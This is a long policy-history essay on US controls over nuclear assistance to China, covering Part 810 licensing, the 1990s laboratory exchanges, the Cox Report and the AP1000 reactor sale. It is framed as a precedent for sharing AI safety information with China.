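# US licensing of nuclear safety cooperation with China as a precedent for sharing AI safety information

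## How United States law controls nuclear help to other countries

United States law forbids most nuclear technology assistance to China unless the Secretary of Energy authorizes it, but it restricts help with reactor safety less than help with reactor design. These long-standing rules are an attempt to license safety help to a rival while withholding the technology itself. Officials who must decide what to tell Beijing about the safety of artificial intelligence face the same question of whether a government can do both.

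The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 places three layers of control on American companies' nuclear business abroad: an agreement between governments, a licence for exporting hardware and nuclear material, and a separate permission for sharing knowledge.

### The three layers

A 123 agreement, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, is an agreement between governments that sets the terms of civil nuclear trade. The United States and China renewed theirs in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018). Such an agreement makes trade possible, but the exporter still needs permission for the particular item.

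For equipment and material, that permission comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that also licenses domestic reactors. Its export rules are Part 110 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* (1978), available in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. In these rules, "export" means a physical transfer, and the controlled items include whole reactors, enrichment plants, reactor components, uranium, plutonium and nuclear-grade graphite.

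When a company applies to export a reactor, the executive branch first judges whether the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". If that judgment is unfavourable, the NRC must refuse. Otherwise, the NRC must itself find, before it can approve the export, that international safeguards will apply, that nobody will use the export for a nuclear explosive, that the recipient will guard it adequately and will not pass it on without American consent, and that a 123 agreement covers it.

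Part 110's export rules for China fall between the strictest and the most lenient. China is on neither the embargoed list, which includes Iran and North Korea, nor the list of restricted destinations, so exporters can send it small quantities of some nuclear materials under standing licences. However, it is not on the list of places, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, that can receive reactor components under such licences.

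The Energy Department controls the export of nuclear knowledge under Part 810 of Title 10. A company needs an NRC licence to ship a coolant pump to a foreign reactor, but it normally needs authority under Part 810 to send the drawings or an engineer to explain them. Part 810 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015) covers "technology", which means technical data or assistance for the development, production or use of nuclear plant. Technical data includes blueprints, manuals and computer codes. Assistance includes training, consulting and "working knowledge", so a conversation can count as assistance.

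The word "use" matters most for safety. It covers operation, maintenance and repair, and the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) gives operating manuals and repair training as examples. Safety help is therefore controlled by default. Without an exception, an American who taught a Chinese crew to maintain a valve in the primary coolant circuit would need the same kind of permission as one who handed over the valve's design.

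### The ban in section 57b

Part 810 is based on section 57b of the Act, a short prohibition now in title 42 of the U.S. Code. It makes it unlawful for any person to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium containing more than 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight. Natural uranium contains about that share of uranium-235, so enriching it at all brings it within the definition.

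A ban on producing nuclear material is relevant to advice on running a power station because a uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium in its fuel as it runs. Part 810 therefore covers reactors as well as enrichment, fuel fabrication, heavy water production and reprocessing (the chemical treatment of used fuel, which can separate out its plutonium).

At a reactor, the rules cover the vessel and the components inside it or attached directly to it, the equipment that controls power in the core, and the parts that hold, touch or control the primary coolant. They do not cover the rest of the station, which the Department calls the "balance of plant", because coal and gas plants have the same machinery. For the parts that are covered, the Department's guidance sets no minimum percentage of American technology below which the rules stop applying.

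Section 57b makes two exceptions to the ban. A 123 agreement, or a later arrangement under one, can specifically authorize an activity, or the Secretary of Energy can authorize it after determining that it "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". Part 810 implements the Secretary's power through two kinds of authorization. A general authorization is a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms may use. The Secretary grants a specific authorization to one applicant for one described activity.

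Wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or to aid a foreign nation. In December 2022, the Secretary signed a rule that also set procedures for the Department to impose civil fines. The maximum fine in the 2025 text was $127,973 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

### How a specific authorization works

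An American company that wants to give a Chinese utility the design data for a new coolant pump may need permission from the Department of Energy. If it is unsure, it can ask the Department's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control, which normally answers within 30 days, although only a written interpretation from the Department's General Counsel is ordinarily binding. To apply for permission, the company sends a letter to the same office. The letter must identify the applicant and any foreign owners, the recipient and the facility, and describe the assistance in full, with its approximate value. It must also address how significant the technology would be compared with what China already has, and whether China could get something comparable elsewhere.

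Other agencies then review the application. The State Department must concur, which gives it a veto. The NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense must be consulted but cannot block the authorization by themselves. In 1978 Congress required deadlines for collecting these views and procedures for settling disagreements, which suggests it already expected delays. For China and Russia, a 2015 law also requires that the Director of National Intelligence have the chance to present the intelligence agencies' view of the risks before the Secretary of Energy decides.

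The next step is to obtain assurances from the foreign government. The regulation expressly requires written nonproliferation assurances for enrichment projects. The practice with China goes further. The Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that China confirms it will apply the binding nonproliferation obligations of the 123 agreement to particular technology transfers, such as the pump data.

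The Secretary can then make the non-inimicality finding. The Department of Energy (2026) has paraphrased the test as whether an activity is "harmful, adverse, or hostile" to American interests. The applicant does not have to prove that the United States will gain. The eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization* lists ten factors for the Secretary to consider. Five concern the country's nonproliferation record: whether it has a 123 agreement in force, belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, keeps its commitments, complies fully with the treaty, and accepts international safeguards on its peaceful nuclear material. Others concern the transfer itself, including how significant it is relative to the country's existing capabilities and whether comparable help is available from other suppliers. The last is any other factor that may affect American political, economic, competitiveness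 or security interests.

None of the ten factors mentions reactor safety. Adherence to international safety conventions counts, but only for the most sensitive technology, such as enrichment and reprocessing. The Secretary can consider the value of preventing an accident in China only under the last, open-ended factor, which also covers commercial rivalry. The regulation doesn't assign weights to the factors, and a Secretary could find grounds in them for either approving or refusing safety help to China. Since 2018, a policy on China has narrowed that freedom somewhat by adding presumptions of approval or denial.

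For technologies that the Secretary has identified as critical to keep out of Chinese or Russian military programmes, Congress must receive notice at least 14 days before the authorization. The notice must identify any agency that objected or sought conditions. The Secretary may waive the waiting period for an imminent radiological hazard, but must certify the hazard and justify the waiver to Congress within seven days of determining that the hazard exists. This waiver is one of the few provisions for nuclear emergencies in the statute itself.

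The government keeps some control over the transfer after granting permission. The company must report within 30 days of starting work and again within 30 days of finishing, and the Department can demand more information at any time. No authorization covers classified information or any activity that the company has reason to know will help someone build a nuclear explosive. The Secretary may suspend, change or revoke the permission if the company made a material false statement or failed to report, or if the activity later appears inimical to US interests. Revocation can stop further help, but the utility's engineers will still know what they have already learned, so the judgment made beforehand matters more than it would for a shipment of fuel.

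### Which destinations need one

Most American nuclear trade does not go through this procedure, because Part 810 has an appendix of generally authorized destinations. A company may send most reactor technology to a place on that list without prior approval. It must still report to the Department within 30 days of starting, and assure it in writing that the recipient has agreed to limits on passing the technology on. The most sensitive technologies, including enrichment and reprocessing, need specific authorization for every destination.

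The Department of Energy's *Energy Department expands list of Part 810 "generally authorized destinations"* (2025) announced the addition of the Philippines and Singapore, and in June 2026 the department put the total at 51 after the Secretary had added Thailand. China is not on the list in the eCFR's *Generally Authorized Destinations* (2015). Nuclear help to any country not listed there requires specific authorization by default.

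China has a 123 agreement with the United States but is not on the list of generally authorized destinations, which shows that such an agreement is not enough by itself. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page lists the agreement as one consideration, along with a country's nonproliferation credentials and the significance and scope of its nuclear trade with the United States. The Department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), its last rewrite of the regulation, kept China in the specific-authorization group with Russia and India.

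Some general authorizations depend on the activity rather than the destination, so they can apply to China. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* lists exchange programmes that the State Department has approved, work by full-time employees of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a fast track for radiological emergencies and for operational safety help to existing safeguarded reactors.

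### What lies outside the rule

Part 810 does not cover exports that the NRC, the State Department or the Commerce Department has authorized. Commerce handles a sizeable share of these, including process control systems and simulators for reactors. Part 810 also exempts uranium mining, most fusion work and some production of medical isotopes.

The exemptions that matter most for safety knowledge are those for publicly available information and for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the Department's guidance, research that a university does for a corporation is exempt if the university is free to publish the results, but Part 810 applies if the corporation may first remove anything it wants to keep as a trade secret. A paper on reactor operation is exempt even before publication if its authors have clearance to release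 it and clearly intend to publish all the results.

The exemption therefore depends on whether information is public, not on how dangerous or useful it is. If an American utility publishes its analysis of a pump failure, Part 810 no longer applies to that analysis, and a Chinese operator may read it. If the utility keeps the analysis confidential, perhaps to protect a supplier, it needs authorization to send it to China.

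When an employer in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national, the law also treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". For example, an American reactor design office needs specific authorization before it shares controlled files with an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The application must list the engineer's education, work history and every country where the engineer has lived for more than six months. The engineer must sign a promise never to use the technology for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose.

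A colleague of the same nationality who holds permanent residence needs none of this, because the rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. A general authorization also covers foreign nationals who work at NRC-licensed plants, provided they have passed the screening for unescorted access and signed a confidentiality agreement, and their employer reports the arrangement.

### Safety, security and safeguards

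These rules use the terms safety, security and safeguards for different things. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents. Part 810 defines "operational safety" as a reactor's ability to operate in line with national or widely accepted international standards, to prevent runaway chain reactions and radioactive releases and to protect staff and neighbours. Nuclear security means preventing theft and sabotage. Safeguards are checks, mostly by IAEA inspectors, that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. At a single plant, safety staff check whether the cooling pumps will survive an earthquake, security staff check whether an intruder could disable them, and a safeguards inspector counts the fuel.

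The law treats security and safeguards mainly as conditions that a recipient must satisfy, and safety mainly as help that Americans may offer. For example, before the NRC licenses a reactor for export, the foreign government must give written assurance of physical protection at least comparable to IAEA recommendations. Safeguards also limit safety help, because the fast track for operational safety is open only to safeguarded reactors. China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the non-proliferation treaty recognizes, accepts inspections under a voluntary offer that covers only selected civil facilities.

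Some safety knowledge could also be used to cause harm. The Department's guidance names probabilistic risk assessment as an example of operational safety help. In such an assessment, engineers work out which combinations of failures would lead to a serious accident and how likely each one is. A plant operator can use the results to decide which equipment to strengthen first, but a saboteur could also use them to choose targets.

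## 1972–1999: the first safety contacts and the end of the weapons laboratory exchanges

Nuclear contact between the United States and China began with physics, and help with safety followed some years later. In November 1972, nine months after President Nixon visited Beijing, Zhang Wenyu, the director of Beijing's Institute of Atomic Energy, went to the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Premier Zhou Enlai had told him to set up a national programme in high-energy physics, Yanliang Pan writes in *The Foreign Service Journal*. Zhang's visit had a civilian purpose, but his institute had supplied research, components and nuclear feedstock to China's bomb programme in the 1950s and 1960s.

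The two countries had no diplomatic relations yet, so a committee housed at the US National Academy of Sciences arranged many of the visits. About five delegations a year travelled in each direction between 1972 and 1977, according to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the exchanges of the 1990s, so he knows the history well and has a stake in how people judge it.

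His account first mentions reactor safety in April 1979, when a Chinese delegation visiting as guests of the American Nuclear Society spent two days at Los Alamos. The laboratory briefed them on its reactor safety and safeguards programmes, along with fusion and nuclear waste. The visit came less than three weeks after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

In 1981 the United States began sustained work to help China build up its civilian nuclear safety regulation, "nearly from scratch" in Pan's words. The two governments had signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and later accords under it extended cooperation to nuclear safety. China had no nuclear power station at the time, and American companies could not yet sell it one because the two countries had no civil nuclear agreement until 1985. The NRC and its Chinese counterparts therefore worked on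 reactor regulation before there was any American reactor business in China to protect.

Much of this help was training. By the late 1980s, Chinese safety and security specialists were spending months and sometimes years at the NRC and the American national laboratories. Many later took senior posts in China's civil nuclear establishment and introduced American practices there.

Cooperation on safeguards followed a similar course after China joined the IAEA in 1984. The Energy Department's laboratories taught Chinese scientists to measure and account for nuclear material, and by July 1994 five of those scientists had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven. Hecker credits this group with founding China's safeguards system, which was first applied at the Qinshan and Daya Bay power plants.

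### Weapons scientists begin to meet

The same visits brought weapons scientists together. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, came to Los Alamos with a delegation in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years arranging introductions. Few people, even in China, knew of his close ties to the weapons programme. In the early 1980s he got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, which no Westerner had visited before. Agnew walked through the tunnels, said he was interested in geology and took rock cores home for Los Alamos to analyse.

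A group from Los Alamos and the Energy Department followed in June 1990. Only two of its five members were weapons scientists, and the other three worked in intelligence analysis. According to Pan, what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely. Both countries were therefore using scientific contact to collect intelligence well before Congress took an interest in China's collection.

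Chinese weapons scientists wanted to talk partly because they hoped to learn what limits on nuclear testing to expect. In *Controlled Exchanges*, the historian Zuoyue Wang (2019) describes a May 1988 meeting in Beijing between Wolfgang Panofsky, the former head of the Stanford accelerator, and about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years earlier, Deng Xiaoping had overruled the weapons programme and ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The programme's scientists concluded that foreign pressure could suddenly change their work, and they expected Washington to push next for a ban on all tests.

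### The exchange programme of 1994–1998

Hecker visited China in March 1994. American laboratories had been helping Russian ones secure their weapons and nuclear material after the Soviet Union broke up, and he wanted to know whether China had similar problems. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, he found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues concluded from their conversations that China protected its warheads mainly through careful handling. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive accidentally detonates at any single point.

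Hecker proposed a programme that would start with basic science, to build trust, and include nuclear material control and warhead safety. The State Department approved a narrower one. In July 1994 its deputy assistant secretary for nonproliferation, Robert Einhorn, asked the Energy Department to begin scientific contacts limited to arms control and nonproliferation, with other subjects to be added case by case.

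Nancy Prindle, a project manager at Sandia, described how the exchange programme worked in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Three American weapons laboratories took part: Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy joined some projects. Each side paid its own costs and the United States sent no money to China, unlike in the much larger programme with Russia.

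The workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest project covered material protection, control and accounting: guarding nuclear material, controlling access to it and keeping exact records of its quantity. In the summer of 1998, the partners demonstrated a complete system in a vault-type room at the institute near Beijing, using real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the instruments that measure the material without opening or altering it. The Americans provided physical protection sensors, the computer that displayed entries and alarms, and the accounting software.

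Another group compared computer models of how material spreads through the atmosphere, which can help trace a secret nuclear test to its source. In August 1997, American scientists explained to their Chinese counterparts how weapons laboratories advise a government on export controls, and 18 people from the weapons academy travelled 28 hours to attend. Reactor safety was also on the list, but by mid-1998 the two sides had only discussed working together on risk assessment.

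### How the programme kept secrets out

The programme protected weapons secrets mainly through its choice of topics. Methods for guarding a vault are much the same whatever is inside it, so scientists could discuss them without describing a warhead. An interagency group chaired by the State Department set policy for the programme and reviewed its results. The Energy Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council had seats. The United States also limited access to sites. When Chinese weapons scientists asked in 1994 to see the Nevada Test Site, in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, the Energy Department refused.

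China also had secrets to protect. In 1996, the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining, so that monitors could tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the data could reveal the yields of past explosions. The data was sensitive for the same reason it was useful for verification, so a list of approved topics could not permit one use without the other.

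Hecker complains that the controls were too tight. His laboratory had to stay within the approved subjects, and it lost the close ties it had formed with Chinese weapons scientists through earlier visits. It could not follow up the research the two sides had discussed in October 1994. He accepts that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

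These worries had some basis. In October 1994, during the week Hecker's delegation was visiting the weapons academy in Sichuan, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge. His hosts were open about a great deal, but friendly conversations between scientists were not a reliable way to learn what the Chinese government was doing.

### The Cox Report

The House of Representatives created a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, on 18 June 1998. The committee first investigated whether two American satellite companies had passed missile know-how to China. In October it widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories, and its five Republicans and four Democrats adopted its report unanimously on 30 December, according to the Congressional Research Service. A declassified version appeared in May 1999.

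According to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview*, the committee concluded that China had "stolen design information" on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Much of the case came from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with documents containing detailed information about the W-88, a warhead carried on American submarines.

The committee accepted that official discussions in the exchanges were supposed to stay within arms control and material accounting. But visits and conferences also let Chinese scientists meet American ones outside the official sessions, and the committee wrote that this would "facilitate the targeting" of weapons scientists. It added that Chinese scientists had misled the United States about their aims.

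In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999), the Livermore physicist Marco Di Capua replied for the people who had run the exchanges. He pointed out that everyone involved had recognized the risk from the start and had taken steps to manage it, and that the committee had not discussed those steps. This criticism is fair, but it only partly answers the committee, which was concerned about what happened outside the controlled meetings.

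The material the informant brought could not have come from the laboratory workshops, because he produced his documents in 1995 and the workshops did not begin until 1996. Earlier visits could have contributed, but the evidence does not show whether they did. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence, found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) quotes the panel's finding that it could not determine how much of China's information had come from espionage and how much from meetings with scientists, publications, leaks or China's own research.

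The Jeremiah panel therefore recommended a separate assessment of what the United States had lost and gained from the laboratory contacts. The two camps nearly agreed on this point. The Cox committee complained that the government had never definitively weighed the risks of such exchanges against the benefits, and Panofsky made the same complaint about the committee in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*.

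On 6 March 1999, the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker thinks the espionage story remains unproven, but he calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

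The scandal ended the weapons laboratory exchanges. American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, but it was the Chinese government that formally broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. The NRC kept working with Chinese regulators on civilian nuclear safety, and one of its commissioners visited China in the spring of 2001.

Attempts to revive the laboratory exchanges failed because the two sides could not agree on how to describe the earlier cooperation. In 2003 Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote that he was willing to resume. The Chinese general in charge wanted the letter to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". The Cox Report had humiliated his scientists as well, because many Chinese people believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.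 Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal", but not to "mutually beneficial". Later cooperation on nuclear security, including the Center of Excellence in Beijing, went mainly through civilian bodies.

### The locks that the United States did not share

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer could not set it off. The earliest American versions, from around 1960, were fairly simple. Engineers later built the locks deep into the warhead's electronics so that an intruder could not simply bypass them.

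The United States might want even an enemy to have such locks, since an unauthorized Chinese launch would be a disaster for the United States too. When Agnew visited Lop Nur, his hosts asked for help with the technology, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused and told him that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

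The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weaker reason for refusing to help China with advanced warhead locks than the need to keep warhead designs secret. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anybody, but it forbids helping a country make them only if that country is not already a recognized nuclear power, and it recognizes China as one. An advanced lock is part of the warhead, so an engineer who helps to fit one has to discuss how the warhead works. American law treats such design information as secret, so this kind of safety help could never have been authorized under Part 810.

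Chinese scientists raised warhead safety again in 1994. Hecker put it on his list, but the State Department's narrower programme left it out. By then, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. China made other safety improvements by itself. It claimed that its last nuclear test, in July 1996, had demonstrated explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

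### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to compare four cases in which the United States could have helped a nuclear rival or a worrying new nuclear power to secure its weapons: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. He found that complex safety technology passes between two countries only where their engineers already meet regularly.

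The reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down and that they pass on by working together. A simple technology needs little of it. When American officials told their Soviet counterparts about the coded locks in the early 1960s, the device was simple enough that a capable weapons programme could do a lot with the idea alone. A lock inside a modern warhead needs more tacit knowledge, because the recipient's engineers must learn how to adapt it to a design they will not show to anyone, and the donor's engineers must judge what they can explain without giving away their own. People who have worked together for years are better at this and more likely to believe that the offered device contains no hidden trap.

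Such relationships did exist with Russia. American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, and two years later their governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security. It covered topics including storage safety, accident response and the ageing of high explosives (Arian Pregenzer, *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, 2011). In one project, Russian engineers used only Russian technology to build a system for monitoring stored warheads, and Sandia's engineers evaluated the design and test results with them. This comes close to a model for sharing safety expertise without handing over hardware. According to Pregenzer, the agreement expired in 2005, two years before Ding's case ends, though some of the joint work continued after that.

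The United States had much less contact with China and Pakistan, and it did not share its advanced locks with either country. After 2001, it gave Pakistan simpler help, such as training and equipment for physical security.

Two other explanations compete with Ding's. One is proliferation risk, which leads governments to withhold safety technology that might improve the recipient's weapons or be passed on to someone else. The other is political risk, since officials may face a backlash at home for helping a rival's nuclear programme.

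These explanations are hard to separate from Ding's account by comparing the four cases, because they mostly predict the same results. Russia had inherited the experience of 715 Soviet nuclear tests, while China had carried out 45 or 46. Hecker notes that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas the Chinese had more to learn. A slip of the tongue in Beijing could therefore have helped the listener more than the same slip in Russia, which would be a reason for caution even if American and Chinese engineers had met every month. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and not one of its recognized nuclear powers, so the legal objection was far stronger there than for China. Fear of loose Soviet weapons also made helping Russia politically popular in Washington, while the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989 had made helping China unpopular.

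The Soviet case is the strongest evidence against the simple form of the proliferation explanation, because the United States told its most dangerous enemy about the locks at the height of the Cold War. But it revealed very little, which is consistent with both Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology and a government that was careful about risk.

Chinese and American weapons scientists met several times between 1988 and 1994, and warhead safety came up. They then lost touch because officials, who were worried about espionage and Pakistan, confined the programme to other topics. The lack of regular contact probably would have prevented the transfer of an advanced lock, but it was partly a result of those worries. In 2003, political cost was almost the only obstacle to resuming contact. Scientists on both sides and the responsible American official all wanted to resume, but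 the letter failed over the word "beneficial".

Ding's finding suggests that a government that decides to share complex safety technology probably cannot do so quickly unless the engineers on both sides already know each other. It does not show that regular meetings are enough to make a government willing to share.

### Hecker's verdict, and a difficulty with it

Hecker believes that the exchanges were the right policy and that the reaction to the Cox Report was a mistake. In his view, the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons complex, along with early discussions of warhead safety and test-ban verification that might have led to arms control. China modernized its weapons programme anyway and kept cooperating with Russian weapons laboratories, mainly on weapons science and less on safety.

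He has good evidence that the civilian work improved security, because he saw the poor state of Chinese practice in 1994 and has made about 40 visits since. He credits the IAEA with part of the improvement. His evidence for the military sites is weaker. He says at one point that nobody can be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because direct contact had ended, but at another that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites.

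In response to the theft story, he argues that China wanted particular secrets less than it wanted to learn how American laboratories worked, including how they trained people, ran experiments and checked computer codes against the results. This would be a harder problem than theft because, he says, specific information goes out of date, but learning the "how" could last forever. He thinks that Chinese scientists brought this knowledge home from American institutions, and that the weapons academy then rebuilt itself largely on the American model.

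This is another example of tacit knowledge, and it weakens the claim that China's arsenal depends on stolen blueprints. It also supports a better argument than the one the Cox committee made. The long working relationships that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex safety technology are also a good way to learn how to run a weapons laboratory, and classification officers can't redact what visitors learn that way.

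## 1985–2015: selling reactors to China under licence

In July 1985, the United States and China signed the 123 agreement that was required before American companies could sell nuclear reactors to China. The agreement took almost thirteen years to put into practice, and companies could not apply for licences to make these sales until March 1998, three months before the House of Representatives set up the Cox committee.

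This trade differed from the training that the NRC had given Chinese safety regulators since the 1980s. Companies sold designs and equipment, and Chinese buyers could use what they learned to compete with the sellers. But the companies' largest sale was of a reactor designed to be much safer than older ones, so commerce and safety were harder to separate in practice than in the regulations.

### An agreement that waited thirteen years

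The hardest question in the talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), was what China could do with American nuclear material. US law requires a partner country to get US consent before it enriches or reprocesses such material, and China saw this as infringing its sovereignty. The negotiators settled on a clause committing both sides to seek agreement on such activities within six months, but it did not explicitly give Washington the right to refuse. China also rejected IAEA safeguards on what it bought. The agreement instead provided for visits and information exchanges, on terms the governments would arrange later.

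Members of Congress also worried about reports that China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. They let the agreement take effect in December 1985 but barred exports until the president certified that the arrangements for checking on peaceful use would be effective and that China had explained its nonproliferation policy more fully. Neither Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush signed that certification. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by law and demanded a further certification that China was not helping any country without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

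By 1997 Westinghouse and other American companies were lobbying for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion. China wanted the trade too. Just before a summit that October, it joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and Congress's time to object ran out on 18 March. Holding back trade had helped to win real commitments, although the United States continued to sanction Chinese companies for selling sensitive goods to Iran and North Korea.

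Technology transfers then stalled because the two governments disagreed over how China should promise not to pass American technology on. The United States wanted a single blanket assurance, and China offered assurances case by case. By April 2000, the Energy Department had reportedly held up 16 Part 810 applications because of this disagreement. In September 2003, the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes that set out how to decide which technologies needed assurances and how to give them. China then gave assurances case by case, as it had wanted, so many later applications had to wait for their own letter from Beijing.

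### The AP1000 contract

In February 2005, Westinghouse offered to build four of its new AP1000 reactors in China. Reactor construction in the United States had nearly stopped after Three Mile Island, and Pan notes that Westinghouse had failed to sell the design anywhere else. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman signed a memorandum in Beijing in December 2006 that gave Westinghouse the deal. The contract followed in 2007, with an announced value of $8 billion.

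The AP1000 has "passive" safety systems, which use gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water to keep the core cool in an accident. Older reactors generally depend on powered pumps. Westinghouse, the seller, calculated that the risk of core damage was 1 percent of the risk at existing plants. When the NRC approved the design, it singled out the passive systems as the most significant new feature. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, argued that such exports had enabled China to use the safest technologies. If so, the sale of a complete design may have done more for Chinese reactor safety than advice on running older plants could have, but Part 810 treats it as an ordinary transfer of reactor technology.

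China also bought the knowledge to build the reactors itself. It received a non-exclusive licence to use the AP1000 technology at home, and Westinghouse kept its intellectual property. Chinese engineers could modify the design, but China could export the modified versions only in a marketing alliance with Westinghouse. This account of the terms comes from the Congressional Research Service, which took it from Baker Donelson, a law firm that represents the nuclear industry.

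The contract made an exception for a "large passive plant", in effect a bigger AP1000. China could sell this plant to any country except the United States and Japan, subject to American export control law. Westinghouse had the right to take part in such sales to the extent that the plant used AP1000 technology, and China had to compensate Westinghouse if it was left out.

The transfer led to two Chinese designs. The CAP1000 is the Chinese version of the AP1000, and the CAP1400 is the larger plant anticipated in the contract. By August 2015 the first four Westinghouse reactors were under construction and China planned 32 more, with its own companies doing a growing share of the work. The Congressional Research Service judged the transfer crucial to China's export plans, because few people believed China had a competitive reactor without it.

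To carry out the contract, Westinghouse needed NRC licences for the components and specific authorization under Part 810 for the design data, manuals and training. The authorization depended on written assurances from the Chinese government that it would use the technology only for peaceful purposes and not pass it to another country without American consent.

The second assurance gave Washington a say over future CAP1400 exports. It also went beyond what international rules required, according to Matt Bowen's *Enabling Nuclear Innovation* (2017), a history of Part 810 licensing written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American group that promotes advanced reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, requires the supplier's consent to retransfers of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology, but not of power reactor technology. American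 officials asked for the assurance in all specific authorizations except those for deemed exports.

Westinghouse knew that it was training its replacements. After a similar contract with South Korea in the 1980s, the value of the equipment American companies supplied per reactor fell from several hundred million dollars to about $100 million by 2006. Baker Donelson estimated that the first Chinese contracts supported about 8,000 direct jobs in the United States, but that as many as 20 further reactors would support only 2,000 to 2,500. Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center and opposed easy terms for China, also attacked the economic case, pointing out in *US-China Civilian Nuclear Cooperative (123) Agreement* (2015) that Westinghouse belonged to Japanese and Kazakh companies, so the proceeds went abroad. His objection weakens the argument about profits more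 than the argument about jobs at American suppliers.

A licence cannot prevent hacking, and American prosecutors allege that China used this means to get more than the licensed transfer provided. In May 2014 they indicted five Chinese military hackers and accused one of them of stealing confidential AP1000 design specifications from Westinghouse, along with emails about the company's strategy for negotiating the technology transfer.

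The United States got some knowledge back. Pan writes that lessons from licensing and building Westinghouse's AP1000 in China helped the project at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where the design was also new.

### The 2015 renewal

The first agreement was due to expire at the end of 2015. The two governments signed a new one in Beijing that April, and President Obama sent it to Congress eight days later. Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against it, but the Senate did not act before the review period ended on 31 July. NEI's *US-China Nuclear Trade Agreement Produces American Jobs, Advances Safety* (2015) announced on 9 November that the agreement was in force.

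The new text gave China advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel and to enrich uranium to below 20 percent, at sites under IAEA safeguards or eligible for them. In return, the United States gained the right to track its material in China, which the 1985 agreement had not provided. Sokolski warned that China could extract weapons-usable plutonium from the used fuel. The Congressional Research Service thought this improbable, partly because it did not expect China to enlarge its arsenal much. China has since built up its nuclear forces, so that reason no longer holds. A better reason to think it improbable is that China already had military plutonium from dedicated reactors, and no country had used light-water reactors like the AP1000 to make plutonium for its weapons.

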